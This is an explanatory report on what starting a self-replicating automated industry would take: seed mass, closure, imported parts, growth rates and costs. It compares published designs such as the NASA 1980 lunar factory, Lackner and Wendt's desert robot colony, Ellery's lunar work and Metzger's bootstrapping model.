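# The capital, labour and time needed to start a self-expanding automated industry

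## What is being estimated, and in what units

A self-expanding automated industry is a set of machines, robots and factories that can make more of the same, so it grows without more human workers. Nobody has built one. Engineers have studied the idea since the 1940s, often for use on the Moon, and AI researchers have recently taken it up because AI could replace the people who now run and repair factories. The practical question is how much equipment, money and time it would take to start one.

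Published answers vary widely. Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes a 50 kg robotic metal workshop. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose starting a lunar industry with as little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the NASA summer study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), settled on a 100-tonne lunar factory. Feynman also remarks that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself physically is "the entire economy", and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, works at that scale.

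Estimates vary mostly because they measure different things. The seed (the machines, materials and equipment from which growth starts) can be very small if difficult parts can be bought, somebody else supplies the control and designs, and a single working copy counts as success.

| Seed | Supplied from outside during growth | Control | The start is complete when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg workshop (Feynman) | Steel, lubricant, electronics and power at first; later a 1 kg pack of parts per copy | AI in a remote data centre, with some human help | the workshop has built a working copy |
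| 12 tonnes on the Moon (Metzger and colleagues) | Electronics and robot parts, falling to nothing | Human operators on Earth, then mostly the robots | the industry makes everything locally |
| 100-tonne lunar factory (Freitas and Gilbreath) | Ideally nothing, perhaps a few per cent of mass | The factory's own computers | it can make 100 tonnes of its own components a year |
| A national economy (Binder) | Ideally nothing | AI and robots in place of workers | machines can do all the work |

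### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In 1802, William Paley imagined a watch that produces other watches, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The mathematician John von Neumann developed the first serious theory of self-replicating machines. He sketched it in a talk at a Pasadena symposium on 20 September 1948, later printed as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and presented it in full in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, according to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*. Arthur Burks edited von Neumann's posthumous book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published in 1966.

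Von Neumann's machine has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that describes a machine in code. The building unit follows the tape as instructions and assembles the machine it describes. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the result is a second machine with its own tape. Because the tape is copied as well as followed, it doesn't need to include a description of itself. This answers an old objection that a machine containing its own description would also have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever.

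In the physical version of the model, the machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the right one and joins it to the others. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the parts come free and are already fairly complicated, which weakens the model. Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts decides how hard the problem is. In a 1949 passage reproduced in the historical chapter *From Idea to Reality*, he advised choosing parts "neither too large nor too small". The NASA team's example of the easy extreme is a robot that reproduces itself just by pushing a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Such an example teaches us nothing about industry. Von Neumann's theory shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but it leaves out fuel, energy and repair, and gives no figure for the factory needed to make the parts.

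### Closure and imported parts

Closure is the share of the inputs needed to copy a system that the system makes or gathers itself. The engineering section of the NASA study, *Feasibility*, covers closure in matter, energy and information, and treats the range of parts as a separate problem. One factory can score very differently on these four measures.

Authors most often quote closure by mass. A plant that smelts its own steel and buys its electronics may reach 98% by mass while making a much smaller share of the types of part it contains, because electronics are light but include many different parts. Energy closure asks whether the system generates its own power in the right form. Feynman's workshop at first lacks energy closure because it draws about 3 kW continuously from outside. Information closure asks whether the system supplies its own control and instructions. It is incomplete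 under teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, however many parts the robots make.

Authors disagree about whether that last gap matters. Freitas and Merkle call a manufacturing economy self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, whether people or computers control it. By that definition, the factories of the United States, taken together, already qualify, and Freitas and Merkle cite them as proof that complete closure in materials and energy is possible. The definition suits questions about parts, but not questions about growth without more workers. Such growth requires full automation, which means that machines can do every task production needs, including making and repairing machines.

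*Feasibility* separately tests whether a system can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that can grind ball bearings, but only at a tenth of the rate its copies require, has the right kind of machine and passes the first test, but fails the third. Closing each gap requires another machine, whose parts the system must also make. The list of parts never ends if making each part requires more than one new part on average, but it is finite if the average is below one. A finite list can still be long. At an average of 0.9, for instance, each part on the original list leads to a total of ten, including itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on).

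Imported parts are the components a system cannot make for itself. Many authors call them "vitamins", because people can reproduce themselves but must get vitamin C from food. Studies of space manufacturing from around 1980 put attainable closure at 90 to 96% for particular products, which leaves 4 to 10% to import. Microchips are at the top of nearly every list of imported parts. Making a few ounces of chips takes many tonnes of equipment, and Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs some 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. Designers can make the seed much lighter by importing chips instead of making them, but they must then buy chips for every copy.

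### Growth rates and the size of the seed

Replication time is the time a machine or factory takes to make one copy of itself. Doubling time is the time in which the total stock of productive equipment, or its output, doubles. The two are equal if every machine builds its copy alone, keeps working and never wears out. If the machines pool their work, the doubling time falls to about 0.69 of the replication time, because every finished unit starts contributing sooner. *Feasibility* gives figures for a factory with a replication time of one year. After ten working years, including one for setting up, there are 512 factories if each builds alone and 12,367 if all of them work together on the next unit. Doubling time increases when machines break down or when output goes to customers instead of new equipment.

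With a constant growth rate g per year, a stock K0 becomes K0 × e^(gt) after t years, and the doubling time is 0.69/g. The time to grow from K0 to a target K* is

t = ln(K*/K0) / g

At one doubling a year, g is 0.69. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so a millionfold expansion takes 13.8/0.69, or 20 years. A seed ten times as large saves ln(10)/0.69, or 3.3 years, whatever the target. Starting with a 100-tonne seed instead of a 50 kg seed, a factor of 2,000, saves 11 years. Halving the doubling time to six months would cut the millionfold expansion from 20 years to 10. The seed would have to be a thousand times larger to save as much time without faster doubling.

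So the growth rate usually deserves more attention than the seed. This assumes that small and large seeds grow at the same rate with the same closure, but engineers disagree about how size affects growth. Feynman expects small machines to copy themselves faster, since a tool at one fifth of the scale has one fifth of the distance to travel. The NASA team found that several subsystems, including chemical processing, were already close to the size below which they stop shrinking in proportion.

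### Why a small import share matters

Suppose that a fraction v of the mass of every copy comes from outside. If the stock grows as K0 × e^(gt), yearly imports are v × g × K0 × e^(gt), so they grow at the same rate as the industry. A lower v reduces the amount imported each year but doesn't change that growth rate.

With v = 2%, a 100-tonne seed and one doubling a year, imports are 2 tonnes in the first year, about 2,000 tonnes in the eleventh and about a million tonnes in the twentieth. Cutting v to 0.2% delays each of these import levels by 3.3 years, the same shift as a tenfold change in the seed's mass would produce. To keep imports constant, the industry would have to halve v every time it doubled in size.

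Feynman's scheme has a v of about 2%. Once the workshops have their own steel mills and windmills, each 50 kg copy still needs a "starter pack" of about 1 kg, which contains the electronics, copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels and other things that are neither steel nor lubricant. He plans a billion workshops, which would need a billion packs, or a million tonnes. He estimates a replication time of five weeks, so the last doubling alone would use half a billion packs in that time. The 2% also understates the packs' importance because it is a share of mass. One reader objected that most of the effort lies in the packs and not in the steel, and Feynman, who defends the 2%, agrees that their contents are worth far more per kilogram. If they cost fifty times as much per kilogram as everything else, they would account for about half of the value.

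Distance makes the problem worse. Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), prices delivery to the Moon at $2 million per kilogram, so a 1-tonne seed costs $2 billion to deliver. Spread over a million copies, that falls to $2 per kilogram of factory, but only if the copies use almost no imports. If 2% of each copy still came from Earth at the same price, the cost could never fall below $40,000 per kilogram, and reaching $2 would require an import share below one in a million. Ellery therefore calls for closure near 100%. Metzger and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a simulation in which launching chips alone becomes too expensive within a few decades if the lunar industry never makes its own.

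On Earth there are no launch costs, and growth is limited by what suppliers can deliver. If they can provide at most M tonnes of imported parts a year, the industry can add at most M/v tonnes of equipment a year. For example, a million tonnes of parts a year at v = 2% allows 50 million tonnes of new equipment a year. Once the industry reaches this limit, its growth is linear. Incomplete closure therefore doesn't prevent the industry from starting, and may be the cheapest way to start, but to keep growing exponentially past this limit, the industry must make the remaining parts itself or have its suppliers expand too.

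### Four budgets

Estimates of the cost of starting a self-expanding industry often fail to separate four budgets: the seed, the development of machines and software that do not yet exist, the labour that runs the system, and the supplies it buys while it grows. The seed and development are paid for once, while spending on labour and supplies rises with the size of the industry unless autonomy and closure improve.

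The 12-tonne figure combines a seed with later supplies. The first set of machines in the model of Metzger and colleagues weighs about 7.7 tonnes, and the rest arrives over the following years. The figure excludes development and labour. Metzger and colleagues say they did not assess the cost of developing the technology or of operating the robots from Earth until the robots can work alone. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) later applied the cost per tonne of the International Space Station to 12 to 42 tonnes of lunar hardware and got $17 billion to $60 billion. He expects this to be too high because factory equipment need not meet the standards for crewed spacecraft. He also wants a lunar outpost beside the machines so that astronauts can find and repair faults. This would be an additional cost, and he cites an estimate of $88 billion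 for an outpost, so it might cost more than the factory.

The effort of developing a small seed can exceed the effort of building it by even more. *Self-replicating systems* (Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980) laid out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. Feynman expects a seed that a person could almost lift to require "a large project and many years of effort".

Labour scales in the same way as imports. If one operator can look after ten robots, a hundred robots need ten operators and a million need a hundred thousand. Feynman concludes that as the number of workshops in his own machine rises exponentially, the human help each one gets has to fall exponentially. Remote operation may be a sound way to begin, but the industry's growth still depends on hiring more operators.

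### Kinds of evidence

Engineering designs list the machines in a seed and add up their masses. They can reveal a missing process, but the masses and speeds remain guesses until somebody builds the equipment. Prototypes give firmer evidence, but about less of the system. The RepRap, a 3D printer that prints its own plastic parts, demonstrates closure for those parts but not for its motors or electronics. Existing plants show how many people production still employs and the minimum efficient scale, which is the smallest plant size at which unit costs are near their lowest. If a seed's plant is much smaller than that, its operators must make the product at a higher unit cost or buy it.

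Records of past industrial build-ups show the construction lag, the time between spending resources on new equipment or buildings and getting output from them. Those industries used human workers, so the records show a pace that has been achieved, not an upper limit. Economists use growth theory to work out what follows if machines can replace labour, and whether growth then depends on a minimum starting size.

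g can be estimated from national accounts. In *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, Binder uses input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. From these he computes the maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest growth an economy can sustain with given production methods if it reinvests all surplus output. The result is a doubling time of about a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows for further ways to speed up production, and there he gets four to eight months. The tables describe an economy that already has all its industries, so this method gives a growth rate but not a minimum size for the seed.

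## Designs for complete seed factories

Several engineers have tried to estimate the size of a seed by listing the machines it would need. The fullest list for a whole factory comes from the 1980 NASA summer study, in which a small team at the University of Santa Clara worked for about ten weeks on self-replicating systems. One member was Robert Freitas, who had just designed a space probe that copies itself. Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt later designed a factory for a desert, and Alex Ellery designed one for the Moon. These designs differ from the NASA factory mainly in their materials.

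### The 100-tonne lunar factory

The NASA seed unfolds into a disc 120 m across. Five robots pave the ground by melting soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory, carry soil in and take waste out as landfill. Inside, a chemical section extracts elements from the soil, a fabrication section turns them into parts, and an assembly section joins the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells 3 to 4 m above the ground supplies the electricity. New equipment is added at the rim, so the disc grows outward.

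Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for a seed that makes 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year:

| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 | – |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–20 |
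| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2 | 16 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22 | – |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

The 100-tonne total is a round number within a wide range. It omits the plant for making computer chips, listed in an appendix at 7 tonnes and 20 kW. Chemical processing accounts for most of the uncertainty. The team estimated it by scaling plants from earlier space studies, with very different processes, in proportion to the amount of soil they handle.

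The team chose 100 tonnes mostly for reasons that had little to do with what a factory needs. NASA could plausibly land that much, since it was very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. It lay between the 15 to 107 tonnes of earlier designs for partly self-replicating lunar factories and the 433 tonnes of Freitas's probe. Robert Frosch, a former head of NASA, had already used the figure in public. The one technical reason was that equipment can only be shrunk so far. The smallest practical plant for dissolving lunar rock in acid weighs about 1 tonne, and the seed has two of 1.25 tonnes each. The team picked the replication time of one year in much the same way, then checked whether the machines could meet it. Freitas and Gilbreath write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

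The year is a working year, which lasts two calendar years in the study's growth table. That ratio fits a solar-powered factory that spends half its time in the dark. Unpacking and paving take the first working year and building the first copy takes the second, so the copy is ready about four calendar years after landing. In the study's best-known projection, output reaches a million tonnes a year after ten working years, or 20 calendar years, if the factories pool their work.

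### Counting the materials

American industry commonly uses 84 elements. A lunar factory that needed all of them would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some are so rare that it would have to process enormous amounts of soil. The team therefore started with a short list of structural metals, building materials and materials for electronics, then added whatever was needed to produce them. These additions included hydrofluoric acid to separate the metals in lunar rock from the silica, sodium to turn the resulting fluorides into metal, sodium hydroxide to make the sodium, and chlorine to purify boron for chips. The team checked what each addition required until it found nothing more to add. The final list has 18 elements, 12 kinds of mineral and 11 other process chemicals. It includes no plastics or rubber. It also has no copper, so the wiring is aluminium wrapped in basalt fibre.

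The next step was to check whether the soil contains enough of each element. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the method. For each element n they calculate an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that yield enough of that element for one kilogram of factory:

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

Here O_n is the element's share of the factory's mass, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, assumed to be 0.93 for every element. The soil of the lunar plains is about 13% iron, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. Hydrogen makes up only 55 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was just 0.2% hydrogen would need 39 kg.

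If the same soil passes through all the extraction steps in turn, the scarcest element determines how much the robots must dig. A factory that digs only R kilograms per kilogram of output gets the fraction R/R_n of what it needs of each scarce element n, where R_n is the amount of soil per kilogram of output that would meet the need in full. Adding up what it gets of each element it needs gives its closure by mass.

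Freitas and Zachary applied this to three compositions. With the 84 elements of American industry, full closure takes 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. With a simpler 28-element average of American consumption it takes 1,631 kg, and with the team's own 18 elements only 45 kg. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg is enough for 90% closure. Going from 90% to full closure therefore multiplies the soil needed by more than 100 for the first two compositions and by at least three for the third. Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10%, and Metzger and colleagues later gave this as one reason not to land a complete factory at the start.

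For the detailed design, the team assumed a ratio of 40, which means digging 4,000 tonnes of soil a year. This is below the 45 they had calculated and would leave the factory 11% short of its scarcest element. That much soil contains plenty of iron, aluminium and silicon, but only about 200 kg of hydrogen. The team assigned 39% of the hydrogen to water, most of which goes into plaster for moulds, 27% to ammonia, 10% to sulphuric acid and 19% to five other chemicals. The remaining 5% is an allowance for leaks. A factory can recycle its hydrogen, but every copy needs its own stock. If hydrogen ran short, the factory could dig more soil, copy itself more slowly, look for soil with more hydrogen or import a little from Earth.

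These calculations are the most reliable part of the study because they use measurements of lunar soil samples. Their figures for the factory's composition are less certain because nobody had a list of its parts.

### Parts, energy and control

The team did not show that the factory could make all its parts. They estimated that a full parts list would take tens of thousands of hours to compile, and reasoned instead from an imaginary typical part weighing 0.1 kg. A 100-tonne seed would then have a million parts, which they assumed to be of about 1,000 kinds. Most machines consist of bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and similar pieces, and the team argued that four processes could produce them: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal from vapour, drawing basalt fibres and cutting with a laser.

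They also checked whether casting would be fast enough. A robot that casts 100 parts in each 52-minute cycle will produce a million parts in a working year if it never stops, and has about half a minute to shape each mould. This is a reasonable test for an average part, but a factory can fail because it lacks an unusual one. The acid plant alone has 111 pipe junctions, each of which needs at least one valve, with sensors, that can survive hydrofluoric acid. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued more generally that a finite set of machines can make every existing machine, because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part. This is true, but the set could be as large as the world's industry.

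Energy closure looks better. The nominal seed draws 1.7 MW, or about 150 kWh per kilogram of equipment it makes. That is roughly ten times what an aluminium smelter uses per kilogram of metal. The disc covers 11,300 square metres and receives about 15 MW when the Sun is overhead, so solar cells that are 11% efficient would be enough. A disc of this size could not supply the upper estimate of 11.5 MW, because the cells would have to convert three quarters of the sunlight. The team thought the lower estimates more likely, since dissolving rock in acid takes less energy than melting it.

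The NASA team planned to make chips on the Moon, whereas some later designs import their electronics. Freitas and Merkle stress this point and describe the goal as full closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information. The factory might therefore still need Earth mainly for supervision. Its own computers could run everything, people on Earth could operate the machines remotely, or a crew could live there. The team estimated that running the factory would take 16 billion bits of computer memory and that a complete description of it would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which is now a trivial amount of storage. The estimate doesn't measure how hard it would be to write software that can find and repair a burst pipe. The team expected the necessary automation within 10 to 20 years, given enough funding.

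### Freitas's space probe

Freitas's earlier design shows how much the choice of materials matters. His probe was meant to travel to another star and copy itself there from local material. Freitas and Merkle give it a mass of 443 tonnes without fuel and a replication time of 53.7 years. The NASA study gives nearly the same mass, 433 tonnes, but cites a replication time of 500 years, about nine times as long, for a system of Freitas's that extracts 84 elements from asteroid rock.

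Freitas based the composition of the probe's seed on statistics for American consumption of materials from 1972 to 1976. The seed therefore reflects the mix of materials used in a national economy, including rare elements, rather than the needs of the simplest machines that could do the job. The extraction ratio for the 84-element system is 26,800, so a 443-tonne copy would require 12 million tonnes of rock. Even spread over 500 years, that is 24,000 tonnes a year, six times what the NASA factory digs. The NASA team reduced the copying time to one year largely by leaving out most of those elements.

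### Lackner and Wendt's desert colony

Lackner, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Wendt, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had the idea for a colony of small specialised robots in 1992 and published it in 1995. They called the robots auxons, from the Greek for "to grow". In *Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass describes how some auxons scrape up topsoil, some carry it to electric ovens, and others make the resulting metals into machine parts and solar panels or put the parts together. Each robot reacts to what is happening nearby, without a central computer. Freitas and Merkle add that the robots are 10 to 30 cm in size, with about one for every 10 square metres, and run on a grid of electrified ceramic track. Kilns 8 m long bake more track as the colony spreads.

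Metals in ordinary soil are mostly bound to oxygen. Lackner and Wendt wanted to avoid fluorine, on which the NASA process depends, because it is scarce. They separate the elements with heat instead, in a ten-step cycle whose main reactions are these:

1. Hot silicon takes the oxygen from compounds of iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium. This leaves the metals and silicon dioxide.
2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the silicon dioxide, which gives back the silicon and produces carbon monoxide.
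3. Carbon monoxide reacts with hydrogen to form carbon and water.
4. Carbon takes the oxygen from aluminium oxide and leaves aluminium.
5. Electricity splits the water, and the hydrogen goes back into the cycle.

After a first supply of silicon and carbon, the cycle makes its own reagents. It takes in soil and electricity and produces metals, silicon and oxygen. The drawback is that temperatures reach 2,300 °C. Lackner and Wendt admit that hydrogen leaks easily at 1,800 °C, and in air it can also explode. The chemistry has been used before, in a Reynolds Metals pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon. The plant worked but cost too much to run.

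Lackner and Wendt reply that a colony with plenty of sunlight can afford to waste energy. But energy spent on heat isn't available for growth. If energy is what limits the colony, the time it needs to copy itself is

T = m × e / p

where m is the mass of equipment per square metre, e is the energy needed to make a kilogram of it, and p is the average electric power per square metre. Suppose that desert sunlight averages 200 W per square metre over day and night and that the panels convert a tenth of it. Each square metre then yields about 67 kWh in 4.6 months, the replication time that Freitas and Merkle give. At 15 kWh per kilogram, about what smelting aluminium takes, this pays for 4.5 kg of equipment. Freitas and Merkle put the auxons at about 20 kg. If that is the mass of one robot, the robots use up 2 kg of the allowance, which leaves 2.5 kg for the panels, track and kilns. An ordinary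 glass-covered solar panel weighs about 10 kg per square metre, although glass takes less energy per kilogram than aluminium.

Better panels would help, since many now convert at least a fifth of sunlight into electricity. Even so, the published doubling time of three to six months requires a very light colony. The NASA factory has 8.8 kg of equipment per square metre and uses 150 kWh to make each kilogram. In the same desert, with the same panels, it would take more than seven years to copy itself.

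Freitas and Merkle find that Lackner and Wendt showed only that the system needs no outside material for its process chemicals, which all consist of the ten most common elements in the soil. Lackner and Wendt did not work out what the robots, furnaces, sensors and chip plant would be made of, although Bass says the system needs no outside material at all. They also did not try to draw blueprints, since their aim was to find out whether anything made the idea impossible, so their estimate of the development cost is vague, at $1 billion to $100 billion.

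Bass also writes that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover North America in ten years. But ten years allows only twenty doublings, which would bring the colony to about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering the continent would take 32 doublings, or 16 years at that rate. Doing it in ten years would require a doubling time of just under four months, which is within the published range.

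At one auxon per 10 square metres, a starting colony covering a football field would have about 500 auxons, or 10 tonnes if each weighs 20 kg. Freitas and Merkle use the 20 kg figure to compare replication time with mass across many designs, but it is not the mass of a seed, because a single auxon cannot copy itself.

### Ellery's motors and vacuum tubes

Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, begins with the motors and electronics that the RepRap cannot print. In his 2016 paper, he argues that the motor matters most because printers, lathes, milling machines, pumps, drills and rovers are essentially arrangements of motors. A factory that can make motors from local materials can make most of its other machines. He tries to reach closure by using as few materials, types of parts and manufacturing processes as possible.

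His group's first attempts show that this was far from routine. One motor used wires that shorten when heated, but the rough surfaces of its printed plastic body caused too much friction. A version in aluminium and steel worked, but at only about one turn per second, because the wires had to cool between strokes. The group then tried a conventional direct-current motor, whose core is made of thin layers of steel separated by plastic. They printed the steel layers as a single piece on a commercial laser machine, with small struts holding them apart, but the struts wasted power by letting stray currents flow through the core. The coils still had to be wound and fitted separately. Ellery uses coils instead of permanent magnets because strong magnets need rare-earth elements, which are too scarce in lunar soil.

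*Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (Ellery, 2024) reports that the group has now printed direct-current motors, extracted alumina from imitation lunar soil and reduced it to high-purity aluminium. Iron would come from the mineral ilmenite on the Moon, and nickel and cobalt from the remains of metallic asteroids buried there. This is progress on materials and one crucial component, but it is still far from a machine that can make a complete copy of itself, including the laser or electron beam that melts the metal.

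For electronics, Ellery rules out a chip factory, which would cost around $10 billion and use about 30 physical and chemical processes. He therefore gives up modern computers and software, as well as efficient solar cells. He proposes simple circuits of resistors, capacitors and coils, which a printer might make, and considers vacuum tubes for computing. As of 2016, he had not yet printed such a circuit.

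Using vacuum tubes makes material closure easier and information closure much harder. The NASA team wanted 16 billion bits of working memory, which vacuum tubes could not provide in a 100-tonne factory. Ellery also wants as little supervision from Earth as possible, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) states that a self-replicating probe would need sufficiently capable AI. The simplest solution is to import the chips and give up full closure.

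In the 2024 paper, Ellery also proposes starting with a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before beginning to copy itself. At his price of $2 million per kilogram delivered to the Moon, this cuts the transport bill from $200 billion to $20 billion but requires a little over three extra doublings. The seed could not be the NASA factory at a tenth of the size, because one acid plant of the minimum size would take up a tenth of the seed's mass and the NASA chip plant would take up most of the rest. The seed would have to do without some equipment until it had grown enough to make it.

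His 2025 paper also argues that nuclear reactors similar to Magnox, an early British type, could be built on the Moon from local resources. Because reactors run through the lunar night, they could roughly halve the calendar time for each copy, if the rest of the factory kept up. Fuel would be hard to obtain, because the lunar soil in the NASA tables contains only 0.8 parts per million of uranium. At 93% recovery, a tonne of uranium would take about 1.3 million tonnes of soil, though a richer deposit would reduce that figure.

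### The designs compared

| Design | Starting mass | Time to make a copy | Closure | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA factory | 100 tonnes | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years | Full for materials, parts and energy as a goal; calculated only for materials | Perhaps supervision |
| Freitas's probe | 433 or 443 tonnes | 54 or 500 years | Full, with 84 elements | Nothing intended |
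| Lackner and Wendt's colony | At least 10 tonnes, if each robot weighs 20 kg | 3 to 6 months | Worked out for process chemicals only | First silicon and carbon; occasional reprogramming |
| Ellery's seed | 10 tonnes, growing to 100 | – | Near 100% as a goal | Some supervision; chips, unless simpler electronics suffice |

None of the starting masses is a calculated minimum. The NASA team chose its figure, Freitas scaled his from national statistics, and the desert colony's depends on the size of its initial field. The replication times are no more certain, since NASA's was a target and the desert colony's depends on how light its equipment can be.

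All four designs also treat space, raw material and a local energy source such as sunlight as free. That is reasonable on the Moon, where the main expense is getting there. Lackner accepts that a colony on Earth would have to take land from other uses. It could also buy ore from a mine. Ordinary soil is about 5% iron and ore from a good iron mine about 30%, so the factory would handle far less material per tonne of iron, but its growth would then depend on the mine and on transport.

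### Crowding on a surface

A factory that builds its copies next door soon runs out of room, even if land is free. If identical units cover a flat surface without gaps, a triangular unit has only three neighbours, a square one four and a hexagonal one six. Freitas and Merkle explain that doubling therefore stops after three generations for triangles, four for squares and five for hexagons. Hexagons stop at five rather than six because a neighbour fills the last free side first. Once doubling stops, only the units at the edge have room for a copy.

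When only the edge of a colony grows, its radius increases at a steady speed, so its area increases with the square of time. Suppose the colony consists of square factories as wide as the NASA seed, and its edge advances by one factory width each working year. After nine years it has about 250 factories, compared with 512 if the number had doubled every working year. After 19 years it has about 1,100, compared with 524,288.

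The NASA team answered that units in the middle can keep working if they can send their products outward. They left roads through the factory that widen towards the rim, so that mining robots could always reach the interior. This removes the geometric limit but makes transport harder as the disc grows. A disc of 12,367 units would have a radius of 6.7 km, and to double within a working year it would have to expand outward by another 2.8 km. Making a tonne of equipment takes 40 tonnes of soil, so most of the chemical processing would probably have to move to the rim, with only finished parts travelling any distance.

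The team also allowed for a factory sending complete seeds to distant sites, where each has open ground on all sides. Exponential growth could then continue until the land ran out, which on the Moon would happen at about 3 billion units. Reaching that number would take about 65 calendar years if every unit built alone. Spreading out helps even if the seeds never move again, because many small colonies have more edge than a single large one with the same total area. A hundred separate colonies have ten times as much edge, so they gain ground ten times as fast.

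## Designs that start with an incomplete factory

A complete seed factory is heavy partly because it needs a machine for every process from the first day. Metzger and colleagues propose landing a smaller set of machines that cannot copy itself, then adding the missing processes on the Moon. Engineers already knew they could make a seed lighter by finding the simplest machines able to copy themselves, or by importing the parts that are hardest to make. Metzger and colleagues believed nobody had suggested growing a complete industry from an incomplete one.

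The first machines would be modern equipment from Earth. They would use poor lunar alloys to build cruder, heavier machines, roughly at the level of the 1700s. Those would build better ones, until lunar industry had caught up with Earth's. Metzger and colleagues expect this to take a few decades instead of three centuries, because nobody has to reinvent the technology and people on Earth can send whatever lunar industry cannot yet make.

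Metzger and colleagues also drop the requirement that every copy be complete. One laboratory could make chips for every site on the Moon, so each copy would not need its own chip plant. Industry on Earth works this way, and sharing a plant removes much of the weight of a complete seed. The industry must still grow large enough to build and supply that one plant.

### The first 7.7 tonnes

The first set has 21 pieces of equipment:

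| Equipment | Number | Total mass (kg) | Total power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution and backup | 1 | 2,000 | – |
| Excavators | 5 | 445 | 1.5 |
| Chemical plant for gases and liquids | 1 | 763 | 5.6 |
| Chemical plant for solids | 1 | 763 | 5.6 |
| Metal and ceramics refinery | 1 | 1,038 | 10 |
| Solar-cell maker | 1 | 188 | 0.5 |
| 3D printers for small parts | 4 | 752 | 20 |
| 3D printers for large parts | 4 | 1,276 | 20 |
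| Assembly robots | 3 | 450 | 1.2 |
| Total | 21 | 7,675 | 64.4 |

Electronics make up 390 kg of this, or about 5%. The refinery turns 20 kg of soil an hour into about 3 kg of product, and the solids plant adds 1 kg. Together they supply just enough for eight printers working at 0.5 kg an hour each, so faster printers would need more refining capacity.

The machines run on solar power. On a polar peak that is in sunlight most of the time, Metzger and colleagues expect them to work 70% of the time. In a year the printers then make

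4 kg × 8,766 hours × 0.7 = 24.5 tonnes of parts

The next set is 2.5 times as heavy as the first, or 19.2 tonnes, so printing it at 24.5 tonnes a year takes about 0.8 year. Metzger and colleagues allow four robot-weeks to assemble each machine at this stage, so three robots can assemble 21 machines in 28 weeks, which is fast enough to keep up with the printing.

This factory makes 3.2 times its own mass in a calendar year, whereas the 100-tonne NASA seed makes half its own mass. Metzger and colleagues point to lighter machines as a reason for the higher output, such as excavators that they and others had recently tested in the field. But this factory also prints simple parts and gets the rest from Earth, while the NASA seed has to make its own motors and chips.

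### From crude machines to full closure

Metzger and colleagues modelled six generations of the industry in a spreadsheet that balances materials, energy, numbers of machines and production time. Machines made of weak alloys need thicker parts, so a second-generation set weighs 2.5 times as much as the original while doing the same work. This ratio, which Metzger's team calls the "crudeness factor", falls to 1.5 in the third generation and is 1 from the fourth onward.

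| Generation | Mass of one set (tonnes) | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | From Earth | Operators on Earth or at a lunar outpost |
| 2 | 19.2 | From Earth | Operators on Earth |
| 2.5 | 19.2 | Crude components made locally, the rest from Earth | Operators on Earth |
| 3 | 11.5 | 90% local, with chips from Earth | Operators on Earth, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | 7.7 | 95% local | Close supervision |
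| 5 | 7.7 | 99% local, including chips | Loose supervision |
| 6 | 7.7 | 100% local | Nearly full autonomy |

Generation 2.5 is no more advanced than generation 2 and works beside it, but it makes other materials, such as plastics and rubber. In the other steps, the old machines are retired when the new ones are ready, except for the robots and solar cells. Metzger and colleagues chose this rule to be cautious, since in practice many old machines would still work. The first robots arrive complete from Earth. From the third generation, robot frames are made on the Moon, but the cameras, computers, motors and sensors still come from Earth.

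The third generation also makes 80 tonnes of construction equipment. The fourth uses this equipment, and another 10 tonnes of metal as reinforcement, to build dust-free laboratories for chip-making. One first-generation set would need more than three years to print 80 tonnes, so the industry must already have several sets by then. In the fifth generation, 120 tonnes goes to six spacecraft that carry industry to the asteroid belt. Their cargo is 72 tonnes of equipment and robots, more than nine times the mass of the first lunar set. Industry in the asteroid belt would be too far away for remote control and regular supplies, so 72 tonnes is a better guide than 7.7 tonnes to what Metzger and colleagues think an independent seed would weigh.

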